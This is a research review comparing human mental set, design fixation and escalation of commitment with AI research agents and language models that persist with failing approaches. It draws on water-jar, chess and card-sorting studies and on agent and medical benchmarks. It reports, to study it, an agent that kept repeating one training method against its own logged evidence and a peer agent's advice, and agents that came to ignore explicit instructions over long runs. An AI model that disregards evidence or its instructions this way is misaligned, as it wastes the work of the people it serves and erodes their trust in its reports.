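# Mental set, design fixation and escalation of commitment as comparisons for AI research agents that persist too long

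## Persistence, perseveration and AI research agents

Perseveration is continuing with an approach after the available evidence favours stopping or switching. It occurs in people and in AI research agents, which are language models that write code, run experiments and act on the results. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to make a small language model better at writing short programs. It tried 14 successive variants of training on worked examples, although its log recorded that scores had stopped rising and a second agent recommended reinforcement learning (training by reward) in 11 of 14 evaluations. The first agent wrote the scripts for reinforcement learning but never ran them.

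Newer models still have this problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier agents write 135 follow-up papers to existing scientific work. Their paper, *Into the Unknown*, lists insufficient backtracking among the recurring weaknesses in the agents' logs. Psychologists have long studied similar behaviour in people as mental set, design fixation and escalation of commitment, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the same explanations apply to agents.

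### When persistence becomes perseveration

The word perseveration comes from neurology. *We Move or Are We Moved?* traces it to Neisser in 1895 and defines it as the inappropriate continuation or repetition of a response or activity, such as a movement, word, thought or strategy. Clinicians still disagree about how to classify it. *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* describes a scheme that distinguishes repeating an earlier response to a new stimulus, prolonging a behaviour that should have ended, and getting "stuck in set", which means continuing an activity or type of response that no longer fits. An agent that trains a model the same way 14 times behaves most like a stuck-in-set patient, though this doesn't imply that the agent has anything like brain damage.

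These clinical definitions all require repetition to be "inappropriate". *The rat's not for turning*, a paper on cognitive inflexibility, notes that habitual responding is everywhere in animal behaviour and allows quick, efficient reactions. In research, giving up too soon is also an error. *Agon* (2026) describes runs in which an autonomous research system dropped an idea after a negative first experiment, when a subtle bug was the more likely explanation. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) names both rigid and excessively volatile research directions as common failures. Its remedy is to have each agent review its recent experiments for signs of either and then write itself a policy on when to change course.

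The same tendency can help on one task and hurt on another. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared versions of a command-line agent trained at different horizons. The longest-horizon version was the best at recovering from errors on tasks that required it. But on one task it succeeded in only 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8 for a shorter-horizon version, and took nearly twice as many steps. Eight attempts is a small sample, but logs from a different task show how the harm can arise. The agent often had a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and broke the script while fixing it.

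### The decision rule

Whether persistence is an error depends on the alternatives. An agent should estimate the expected value of spending its remaining time on each option and choose the option with the highest value. Time already spent does not affect this choice, because it is the same for every option.

Suppose an agent has spent six of its ten hours on approach A. Spending the remaining four hours on A would give it a 10% chance of success. Spending them on approach B, which it has not tried, would give it a 30% chance. Success is worth 100 either way.

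- Staying with A: 0.10 × 100 = 10
- Switching to B: 0.30 × 100 = 30

Switching gains 20. Neither line includes the six hours. They do matter as evidence, because six hours of poor results are a good reason to put A's chance at 10% rather than 40%. But once the estimate reflects those results, counting the hours again is a mistake.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) formalizes this for an agent that must decide whether to acquire one more tool before it stops. Let V be the expected value of what the agent has now, V′ the expected value after the next acquisition, C the cost so far, c the cost of the next step and λ the weight on cost. Stopping yields V − λC, and continuing for one step yields V′ − λ(C + c). The term λC appears in both and cancels, so the choice depends only on the next step's gain and cost, and continuing is at least as good as stopping exactly when V′ − V ≥ λc.

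If B needed six hours in the worked example and everything else stayed the same, it could not finish in the four hours left, so switching would be worth 0. Staying would still be worth 10 and would now be correct.

| | Value of staying with A | Value of switching to B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B needs 4 hours | 10 | 30 | Switch |
| B needs 6 hours | 10 | 0 | Stay |

An observer watching an agent stay with A could not tell these two cases apart. Both logs show six hours of work on A, disappointing results and four more hours on A, and in both cases A fails nine times out of ten. The cases differ in how long B takes, which the logs do not show because the agent never tried B. The final result does not show whether staying with A was the right choice either, because if the agent in the first case gets lucky, its choice was still the worse one on the evidence it had.

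Whether the agent was right to persist also depends on when the decision is judged. In the second case, the agent had six hours left at hour four, which was enough for B. If A's chance of success was below 30% at that point, the agent should have switched. By hour six, continuing with A had become the right choice.

Psychologists face this difficulty with people. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* discusses whether autistic participants' unusually repetitive gambling choices were perseveration. Those with more repetitive symptoms also chose faster in one condition, which suggests they may have settled on a strategy in advance and followed it.

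Experimenters can tell whether an agent persisted too long if they build a task in which they know what the alternative was worth. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool and a limit of eight actions, and then made the tool fail. Sometimes it returned irrelevant paragraphs throughout, and sometimes it recovered after one, two or three failures, which rewarded persistence. One useless result is therefore weak evidence that the tool has failed, since a reworded query may work, but five in a row are much stronger evidence. In an exploratory analysis of the three smallest models, answering after five results they had judged useless succeeded 15–17% of the time, while carrying on succeeded at most 7% of the time. The models mostly carried on, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, answered at that point on 1 of 292 questions.

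Every model whose judgments Zhang and colleagues recorded rated the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, so the failure did not come from misreading the results. Some of the behaviour came from overestimating the value of continuing, as Qwen3-8B did. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. An agent can thus persist because it estimates badly or because it does not act on good estimates. Both count as perseveration because the definition depends on the evidence available, not on how the agent interprets it.

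### Research agents, scaffolds, context and budgets

A language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. A research agent is a language model run in a loop with tools by software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model instructions and a list of the tools it may use, and the model writes an action, such as a command that starts a training run. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the output to the record of the run, which the model reads before writing its next action. The loop ends when the model declares the work finished or the run reaches a limit.

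Scaffolds range from very simple to elaborate. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could only search, look up a sentence and give a final answer. The six-day research runs in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. It gave the agent a computer, access to the open web and the ability to start subagents, which are other instances of a model that work on their own tasks. A subagent can start without the main agent's record, so the main agent could always get a fresh look at a problem.

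The scaffold also affects how long an agent persists. Lee and colleagues found that agents often ended a session without a complete paper, so the researchers relaunched each agent up to five times and had it check its own work. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) recommends a signal that detects when progress has stalled and prompts the agent to reconsider its hypothesis. Some of an agent's apparent persistence may therefore come from the software around the model.

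The context is the text that the model can read at a given moment, including the record of its own earlier steps. Its size is limited, though the limits have grown, and Lee and colleagues ran their models with contexts of one million tokens (the word fragments that models process). In a long run, the scaffold may condense older material to make room, which is called compaction, and details can get lost. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents acknowledged explicit instructions early on but later ignored them, and the researchers link this drift to compaction. For this reason, some scaffolds keep notes in files outside the context. The agent in the opening example had such a log, which recorded the plateau in its scores while the agent kept training.

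A person who has spent six hours on an approach remembers doing so. An agent's only record of such work is text in its context or in files it can reopen, and everything else that shapes its next choice comes from its training and instructions. An experimenter can therefore shorten, rewrite or invent the agent's past, which nobody can do with a human volunteer.

A time budget is the number of hours an agent has for a task, which was ten for the agent in the opening example. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to balance their time against budgets for their own use of the model and for outside computing power, and they could check all three at any time. The decision rule depends directly on the budget, which determines how much time remains to compare. An agent that does not know its budget may have good reason to continue. Zhang and colleagues' basic instructions did not mention the limit on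 actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the researchers also tested versions that stated both.

### Three human accounts and what triggers them

Mental set, also called *Einstellung*, is the tendency to reuse a method that worked before, even when a better one is available or the old one no longer works.

In design fixation, designers copy features, including flaws, from an example they have seen or a design they already know into what is meant to be a new design. Functional fixedness is closely related. It is the failure to see that a familiar object can be used in an unfamiliar way.

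In escalation of commitment, people put more resources into a failing course of action because of what they have already invested in it, or because they chose it themselves. Time, money or effort that they cannot recover is a sunk cost, and the decision rule is to ignore it.

Human experiments on mental set, design fixation and escalation of commitment isolate the trigger for each, but real agent runs seldom do. In the opening example, the agent had earlier success, because supervised training had already raised the model's score from about 5% to more than 60% of the test problems. It also had examples to consult in a library of training recipes, and it had already invested hours in the approach. The log fits all three accounts, so it isn't enough to tell which one explains the agent's persistence.

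### When a human account carries over

An account of human behaviour applies to agents only if it meets three separate requirements. Agents must show the same behaviour. They must respond to the same triggers and to the same moderators, which strengthen or weaken the behaviour. And they must plausibly do so for the same reason.

An invented example shows how an account can pass the test of behaviour and fail the others. A laboratory has 100 people, and an agent in 100 runs, spend six hours on a failing approach and then choose freely how to spend the last four. Eighty people stay with the approach, and the agent stays in 80 runs, so the behaviour matches. The laboratory then repeats the trial with the same poor results but only half an hour invested. Now 40 people stay, while the agent again stays in 80 runs, so the conditions do not match. The agent's instructions turn out to include a line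 telling it to improve a script that implements the failing approach. With that line deleted, the agent stays in only 15 runs, so it was staying because of the instruction rather than the investment that kept people on the approach. Handing the decision to a newcomer with no stake in the approach might therefore help the people, but it would do nothing for the agent.

People and language models can make the same error but differ in how it changes with experience. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test asks participants to work out a sorting rule from feedback, then changes the rule without warning. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) contrasts people, who use the old rule less once they have inferred the new one, with language models, whose use of the old rule did not decrease with more exposure to the new one. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

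Varying a condition can also reveal differences that don't show up in scores. Two of the small models that Zhang and colleagues tested did about as well when told about the limit of eight actions as when the scaffold forced an answer after five useless results. When the researchers doubled the limit, the models that relied on the stated limit answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, while the forced answers came at the same point as before.

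The test of cause is the hardest. Kirgis and colleagues had complete logs of their runs and still disagreed about why the agents did not find new approaches. Their proposed explanations included a lack of creativity, myopia, functional fixedness and "epistemic lock-in". The cause may also lie outside the model. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that an agent became cautious after its first bold experiment failed and would have stayed cautious without outside prompting. It also attributes the agent's incremental steps to the greedy workflow it ran in.

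An agent that persists longer after a larger investment, as people do, may do so for a different reason. Its training text may contain many accounts of people who refuse to give up, or a long record of work on one approach may make another step on that approach the most likely continuation. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested part of this by inserting invented work histories into agents' contexts. Some agents received a record of dead-end searches, and others received a neutral record of the same shape and length. The dead-end record could reduce switching more than the neutral one, so length alone does not explain the effect. But describing the work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference, although responsibility for the original choice is part of the explanation for escalation in people.

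## Mental set in human problem solving

Abraham Luchins, an American psychologist, published the best-known experiments on mental set in 1942. He tested thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traces the design of his experiments to unpublished ones that Karl Zener and Karl Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930.

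### The water jars

Each problem gives three imaginary jars without markings, an unlimited supply of water and an amount to measure out. In one practice problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution takes three steps:

1. Fill B, which gives 127 units.
2. Pour from B into A until A is full, which leaves 106 in B.
3. Fill C from B twice, emptying it in between, which leaves 100.

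Participants solved five problems in a row with the method B − A − 2C, and nothing simpler worked on any of them. Luchins then gave them two "critical" problems, which had a shortcut. In one, they had to measure 20 with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much easier to fill A and pour off enough to fill C (23 − 3 = 20). He followed these with an "extinction" problem, which only the shortcut solves.

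| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C = 20 |
| Critical | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C = 18 |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 (fails) | A − C = 25 |

According to the summary in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), more than 80% of the practised participants used the long method on the critical problems. On the extinction problem, 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice. The set also persisted after the extinction problem. Shulman reports that in one group of college freshmen, 77% of solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method, as did more than 60% of solutions to the two critical problems that came after the extinction problem.

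Luchins claimed that practising more than one problem did not affect the strength of the set. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the shortcut on both critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
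| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the shortcut on both later critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

With only 13 or 14 students per group on average, neighbouring columns differ partly by chance, but the overall decline is steep. Practice also made students faster. Those given 40 practice problems took 18 seconds over the last one, while those given only one took 32 seconds. The students were getting better at the long method while becoming less likely to notice the short one. Counting only correct answers would not have shown this, since 79 of the 81 students got both of the first critical problems right.

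Shulman raised a fair objection to the critical problems. A practised solver finishes the long method in a few seconds and would probably need longer to find the shortcut. By the decision rule, reusing the old method may be the better choice. The objection doesn't apply to the extinction problem, where the old method gives the wrong answer.

A familiar method that still works can also hinder people on practical problems, such as judging risk. People reason about risk more easily when they see counts ("10 of every 1,000 patients") instead of probabilities ("1%"). However, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) describes an experiment in which many participants lost this benefit because they converted the counts back into probabilities, the format they knew.

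Time pressure and stress can strengthen a mental set. Luchins found that people under time pressure persisted more with the long method. In a study that Shulman reviews, Robert Harris threatened participants' self-esteem, for example by criticising them or giving them a problem with no solution. Stressed participants used the long method on the critical problem no more often than others did, but they took longer to solve the extinction problem. In that study, stress made an established set harder to leave but did not make people more likely to form one.

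Luchins also tried to prevent the set. In one variation, participants wrote "Don't be blind" on their papers before the critical problems. The warning helped some of them, but many still used the long method. By 1950, Luchins and his wife Edith judged their countermeasures "on the whole" quite ineffective, according to an abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools. They also tried real jars and water, with little success, and blamed participants' existing attitudes to arithmetic. *Einstellung defused* later reported a weaker set among people who worked with real jars at a sink, so the evidence on this remedy is mixed.

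### A familiar checkmate hides a shorter one

Bilalić and colleagues tested whether mental set also affects specialists working in their own field, not just people who have spent ten minutes on arithmetic. They gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that most serious players learn early, in which the attacker sacrifices the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The researchers asked for the shortest win, set no time limit and had the players think aloud.

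Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate. All six grandmasters found the three-move mate, but only half of the International Masters (the rank below), 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters did. The researchers then showed the players who had missed it the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate, and they all found the three-move mate.

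The researchers used chess ratings, which average 1500 with a standard deviation of 200 points, to estimate how much the familiar solution impaired these players' performance. They gave the altered position to weaker players, who had never seen the original, and looked for the group that solved it as often as the stronger players had solved the original.

| Stronger players, smothered mate available | Found the shorter mate | Weaker players, smothered mate ruled out | Found the shorter mate |
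|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | Class C | 0% |

In each row, the weaker group is rated about three standard deviations, or 600 points, below the stronger group, a gap that normally leaves the weaker player almost no chance of winning. The bottom row is weak evidence by itself, because two groups that both score zero can still differ widely in ability. But a second experiment with four other positions avoided this problem and gave a similar result. Candidate masters found the best move 35% of the time and class C players 47%.

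Other strong players did not expect the effect. Twelve of them saw both solutions to the first position and predicted how many players would find the shorter one. On average, they guessed that 59% of candidate masters would.

In the first position, players who missed the shorter mate spent eight or nine seconds looking for it, about as long as those who found it, so lack of effort does not explain the failures. The players who missed it might have looked longer if they had had a reason to think the smothered mate wasn't good enough, but it did win the game.

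### How the first idea directs attention

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded where candidate masters looked while they worked on the same position. After finding the smothered mate, the players said they were searching for a shorter mate. But they still looked mostly at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. A control group, which saw only the altered position, at first divided its attention between the two sets of squares, then turned to the right ones shortly before announcing the answer.

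The players were unaware of this. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, recall that one player insisted it must have been a different problem after learning that the quick mate had been available all along.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, propose that familiar features of a problem call up a known pattern and a way to deal with it, and that the pattern then draws attention to the parts of the problem that matter for that solution and away from the rest. The solver therefore keeps finding evidence that fits the first idea, becomes more confident in it, and sincerely believes they have considered alternatives. The researchers suggest that the same process lies behind other biases, such as the preference for evidence that confirms existing beliefs.

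The altered position shows that the familiar solution causes the failure, because the researchers changed almost nothing else. The evidence that it does so by steering attention is less direct. Eye movements alone can't establish this, because a player who has already settled on the smothered mate may keep looking at it to check it, in which case the decision would cause the gaze.

*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) adds some evidence that mental set is strongest when the familiar approach works tolerably well. The study gave 17 experts and 17 novices four positions, each with a familiar-looking attack in one corner of the board and a better move elsewhere. In one position the familiar move was good but not the best, and 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. The experts who chose the best move gradually looked away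 from the corner, while the players who chose the familiar move kept looking there until the end. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. The evidence is limited because only one position tested a familiar move that was good but not the best.

A similar pattern appears in the jar task, which requires no special knowledge. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* (2022) summarizes recordings of people thinking aloud as they looked for a new solution. They kept starting with a jar from the old solution. In eye-tracking work, people who never found the alternative kept looking at the jars used in the standard solution.

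### Failing to drop a rule

On Luchins's critical problems, the old method gives the right answer and nothing prompts the solver to look further. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, by contrast, the old method stops working and the examiner says so.

The participant sorts cards beneath four reference cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. A card with two red crosses could go with the first by colour, the second by number or the third by shape. The examiner does not explain the rule and says only "right" or "wrong" after each card. After ten correct answers in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning, for instance from colour to shape.

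Participants cannot avoid the first mistake after the rule changes. A perseverative error is a later mistake in which the participant keeps sorting by colour even though the examiner keeps saying "wrong". Counting these errors takes some care, because a card can match a reference card in two ways at once. For example, two red stars match the two green stars by both number and shape, so that choice does not show which rule the participant was using.

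The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner gave the test to patients before and after surgeons removed part of the brain to treat epilepsy. She reported in 1963 that patients who had lost tissue in the upper outer part of the frontal lobes worked out fewer rules and made more perseverative errors than patients who had lost tissue elsewhere. Some of them could name the possible rules and could say that a choice was wrong while making it. Later studies weakened the link to one brain region, since some people with frontal damage pass the test and some with damage elsewhere fail it. Milner's observation still matters because it shows that people can know a rule has failed without acting on that knowledge. Similarly, the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested rated a search tool's results useless and kept on searching.

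Missing a shorter method and failing to drop a rule are therefore different errors. A person who misses the shortcut in the jar task has had no feedback that their method is failing and has to think of looking for an alternative, whereas someone who makes perseverative errors keeps using a rule despite repeated feedback that it is wrong. The extinction problem combines the two difficulties, because the solver must abandon the old method and think of a new one. Many of Luchins's participants abandoned the old method but could not think of another, and declared the problem impossible.

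The two errors may also respond differently to practice. Crooks and McNeil found that more practice on the jars strengthened the set. But they cite a study of a simpler card-sorting task in which the experimenter tells young children to switch from one rule to another. Some kept using the first rule, regardless of how many cards they had already sorted by it. The difference could also come from the participants' ages or from the range of practice in each study.

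### Whether expertise makes people rigid

If practice strengthens a set, experts might be the most rigid. Jennifer Wiley tested this in 1998 with puzzles that ask for one word that goes with three others. For example, "glass" goes with "plate", "broken" and "shot", but a baseball fan is likely to think first of "home plate". On misleading puzzles like this, people who knew more about baseball did worse than people who knew less. Wiley's explanation, as summarized by Crooks and McNeil, is that experts give more weight to what they already know than to the information in the problem.

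Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg found a similar effect when they changed the rules of bridge. Expert players had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes, although they still played better overall. In another study, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the liquid's surface in a tilted glass, but a more controlled repeat found the opposite.

Bilalić and colleagues object that none of these studies tested experts at their own work. Knowing about baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles, and changing the rules of bridge makes it a different game. When they tested chess players at chess, stronger players were less rigid. On the smothered-mate position, a 100-point drop in rating cut the odds of finding the shorter solution by a factor of 3.67.

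Better players escaped the set more often, either by seeing the best move at once or by finding it later. On the four positions of the second experiment, grandmasters and International Masters saw the best move at once half the time, compared with 25% for masters and 9% for candidate masters. On the three positions where some players saw it at once, those who missed it at first went on to find it in 11 of 12 cases among grandmasters and International Masters, 13 of 24 among masters and 11 of 32 among candidate masters.

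Wiley's results and the chess results are compatible if what matters is whether a person's knowledge includes the better solution. A grandmaster has seen both the common mate and the rare one many times and can recall either. The baseball fan's extra knowledge supplies only the wrong word. Crooks and McNeil's students, who practised a single method up to 40 times, became fluent in it without learning any others. On this view, whether knowledge makes people rigid or flexible depends on whether they know one method well or many.

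Bilalić and McLeod note that even grandmasters failed when the problems were hard enough. In the third chess experiment, 12 specialists in a particular opening saw three similar positions. A standard plan worked in the first but not in the second, because one piece stood on a different square. In the third, that piece was still on its new square, but another change made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, while the other seven specialists all missed it. Most players mentioned the plan and then dismissed it. They stuck with a rejection that had been correct one position earlier, so mental set can also keep people from an approach that has become right.

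### Time away from a problem

A mental set can persist after the conditions that produced it have changed. Bilalić and colleagues report that chess players who had first seen the position with both mates took 78 seconds to solve the altered version, where only the short mate worked, while comparable players who saw only the altered version took 37 seconds. People who repeatedly fail to solve a puzzle with one method may also try that method again the next time they see the puzzle.

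Leaving a problem and returning to it later, which psychologists call incubation, often helps. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod pooled 117 studies in 2009 and found a benefit on average. The benefit was larger when people had worked longer on the problem before the break, and smaller when they spent the break on demanding tasks.

One explanation is that the misleading idea fades from memory during the break, so the person no longer starts from it. Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship tested this in 1989 with picture-and-word puzzles that came with misleading clues. After a longer break, people solved more of the puzzles they had failed before and remembered fewer of the clues. This fits the forgetting explanation, although forgetting the clues may not have caused the improvement. Rest, a chance hint during the break or continued unconscious thinking could also help people solve the puzzles.

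If breaks help because people forget the mental set, they should help most when the set is recent. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* (2018) distinguishes a short-term set, which comes from repeating a solution within one session, from a long-term set, which comes from expertise. Forgetting during a short break could plausibly weaken the first, but a chess master would not forget a familiar pattern such as the smothered mate in that time. A pause alone also would not help an AI agent whose context still holds the full record of a failed approach.

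## Tests of mental set in language models

A language model can acquire a mental set from its training or from the context of the current session.

A language model is trained to predict text, so it tends to give the usual answer to a familiar type of problem. Texts about a drowsy patient on blood thinners often mention a brain scan, because these drugs make bleeding more likely. A model may therefore recommend the scan even when another detail in the question makes it pointless. In people, the counterpart of this training is long expertise, such as a chess master's familiarity with the smothered mate.

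A mental set can also form during a session, as calls to one tool accumulate in an agent's record and make another call to that tool more likely. This is closer to Luchins's experiments, where participants had worked on the practice problems only minutes earlier.

Starting a fresh context removes a mental set that came from earlier steps in a session, because a session does not normally change the model itself. A set that came from training returns in every new session, so it needs a different remedy.

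### Questions that invite a habitual answer

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) tested models on puzzles from the British quiz show Only Connect. Contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four, and some clues are chosen because they seem to fit more than one group. In one puzzle, "Castro" looks like a historical figure beside "Churchill" and "Marx", but it belongs with other gay villages such as Canal Street and Darlinghurst. GPT-4 did significantly worse than the show's contestants, and giving it more solved examples did not help. The result is now mostly of historical interest, and it was also weak evidence of mental set, because a model can fail such a puzzle as easily by not knowing the right connection as by fixing on the wrong one.

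*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) tests for mental set more directly, using M-ARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions that invite a familiar but wrong answer. In one, a drowsy patient takes blood thinners, which suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient has no brain. The correct answer is to gather more information rather than order a scan. Other questions give a test result just past the usual threshold for treatment, then describe circumstances in which that threshold does not apply. The questions require only knowledge that students learn early, so wrong answers are less likely to come from ignorance.

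Five physicians averaged 66%. Among the models, all from 2024 or early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. On a question about an unreliable blood pressure reading, o1 recommended measuring again on the patient's forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. Rechecking a doubtful reading is normally sensible, so the error looks like a usually sound response applied where it doesn't fit.

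Newer models have done better. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave the same questions to models that reason at length before answering. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians. The human average is uncertain (95% confidence interval 55–75%) because it comes from only five people.

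The older models thus showed the behaviour, but there is little sign that the same conditions produced it in them and in people. On each of 20 of the 100 M-ARC questions, most of the physicians answered wrongly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20 and 52% overall, so they were about as hard for the model as the average question. If the same cues had misled both, the model should have done worse on those 20, though so few questions give only a rough estimate. M-ARC also has no matching questions without the catch, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the familiar cue caused it.

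### Changing one detail of a familiar problem

A better test compares a familiar problem with a copy in which one condition has changed. In the old puzzle about a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, the boat holds the farmer and only one of the three, so he needs seven crossings. If the boat holds all of them, one crossing is enough, and a model that still answers "seven" has solved the original puzzle instead of the changed one.

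Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, tested for mental set in medical diagnosis. They chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, then replaced only the findings that told them apart, so that the other disease became the correct diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the 5,383 pairs of original and altered cases and accepted 96% of those they checked. A model shows mental set on a pair if it diagnoses the original case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the altered one.

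The table shows what four of the models did with the altered versions of cases they had solved. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracies and trap rates that Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Original cases solved | Altered: correct new diagnosis | Altered: old diagnosis (trap) | Altered: some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
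| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B, a small medical model | 15% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger habits and fall into the trap more often. The evidence for this is weak. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate of the four models, but mainly because it more often gave a third diagnosis, which was also wrong. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the new diagnosis equally often.

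The paired cases distinguish mental set from ignorance better than M-ARC does, because a model counts as trapped only if it solved the original case. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to build the test, keeping a pair only if at least two of the three agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Yet when the same models had to make the diagnosis themselves, they gave the old one 46–61% of the time. This gap is consistent with habit getting in the way but doesn't prove it, because agreeing with a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding it.

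Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on M-ARC but fell into 61% of the traps in *MedEinst*. One possible reason is that the catches in M-ARC are obvious once noticed, and about half of its questions list "seek more information" among the answers, whereas *MedEinst* requires a model to weigh a few changed findings against a whole case history and choose among 49 diseases. M-ARC's questions are also public, so some newer models may have been trained on them. *MedEinst* did not test any physicians, so it is unknown whether they would fall into the same traps. The *MedEinst* results therefore meet the requirement of similar behaviour but give little evidence on whether people and models respond to the same conditions.

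A drop in score alone would be weaker evidence of mental set. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which small changes to medical questions sometimes cut models' scores by more than half. Such a drop shows that the models relied on familiar patterns only if their wrong answers were the correct answers to the original questions.

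Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors with a scaffold that made Qwen3-32B list the patient's findings separately from its first guesses and check each candidate disease for expected evidence that was missing. The trap rate, the share of altered cases the model should have been able to solve in which it repeated the old diagnosis, fell from 43% to 38%. It fell to 34% when the scaffold could also draw on lessons from separate training cases.

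### Practice problems for models

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, adapted a classroom version of Luchins's design. A problem such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? requires adding the left side and subtracting 3. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the solver can ignore the two sevens and add 5 and 9. If practice on problems without the shortcut produced a mental set, models should then use more steps on the problems with it, or get more of them wrong.

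The practice had no consistent effect. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, two Llama models each solved three of the six shortcut problems without the practice and four with it, while GPT-4o solved four either way. All three models averaged three steps with or without the practice. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the practice helped GPT-4o and the larger Llama model, but the smaller one failed the only problem it had solved without the practice. With six problems per condition, a difference of one problem means very little.

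The data therefore do not support the title. The models used more steps when asked to reason step by step, which Haq and colleagues interpret as a mental set. But those extra steps follow from the instruction, and they appeared whether or not the models had practised. The study does not meet the first requirement for the comparison to carry over, because the models did not show the behaviour. It does not rule out a set in other models or after longer practice.

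### When the working tool changes without notice

Ye (2026) turned card sorting into a task for agents in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*. An agent handles 90 requests in a row, each asking it to find a meeting time and draft an email. It has three groups of scheduling tools, A, B and C, which do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time, and the others return a failure with no explanation. A works for the first 15 requests, then B works instead, and the agent isn't told about the change.

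After the 40th request, Ye saved the session and continued it in three versions. B kept working in the control, A worked again in the second version, and C worked for the first time in the third. Because all three versions share the same history, the control shows how the agent would have behaved without a change. Each of the four main models completed 16 sets of these three runs.

| Requests completed | B keeps working (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
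|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Ye's main measure, set-shifting accuracy, is the share of scheduling calls that go to the working group after each change, multiplied across the changes. An agent that sends half its calls to the right group after one change and 40% after the next scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Different behaviours can produce a low score. GPT-5.5 sent only 25% of its calls to group C after C started working, but it completed most requests because it called C alongside the other groups. Ye calls this retention. Ye uses the term concentration for an agent that commits to one group and keeps calling it after it has stopped working.

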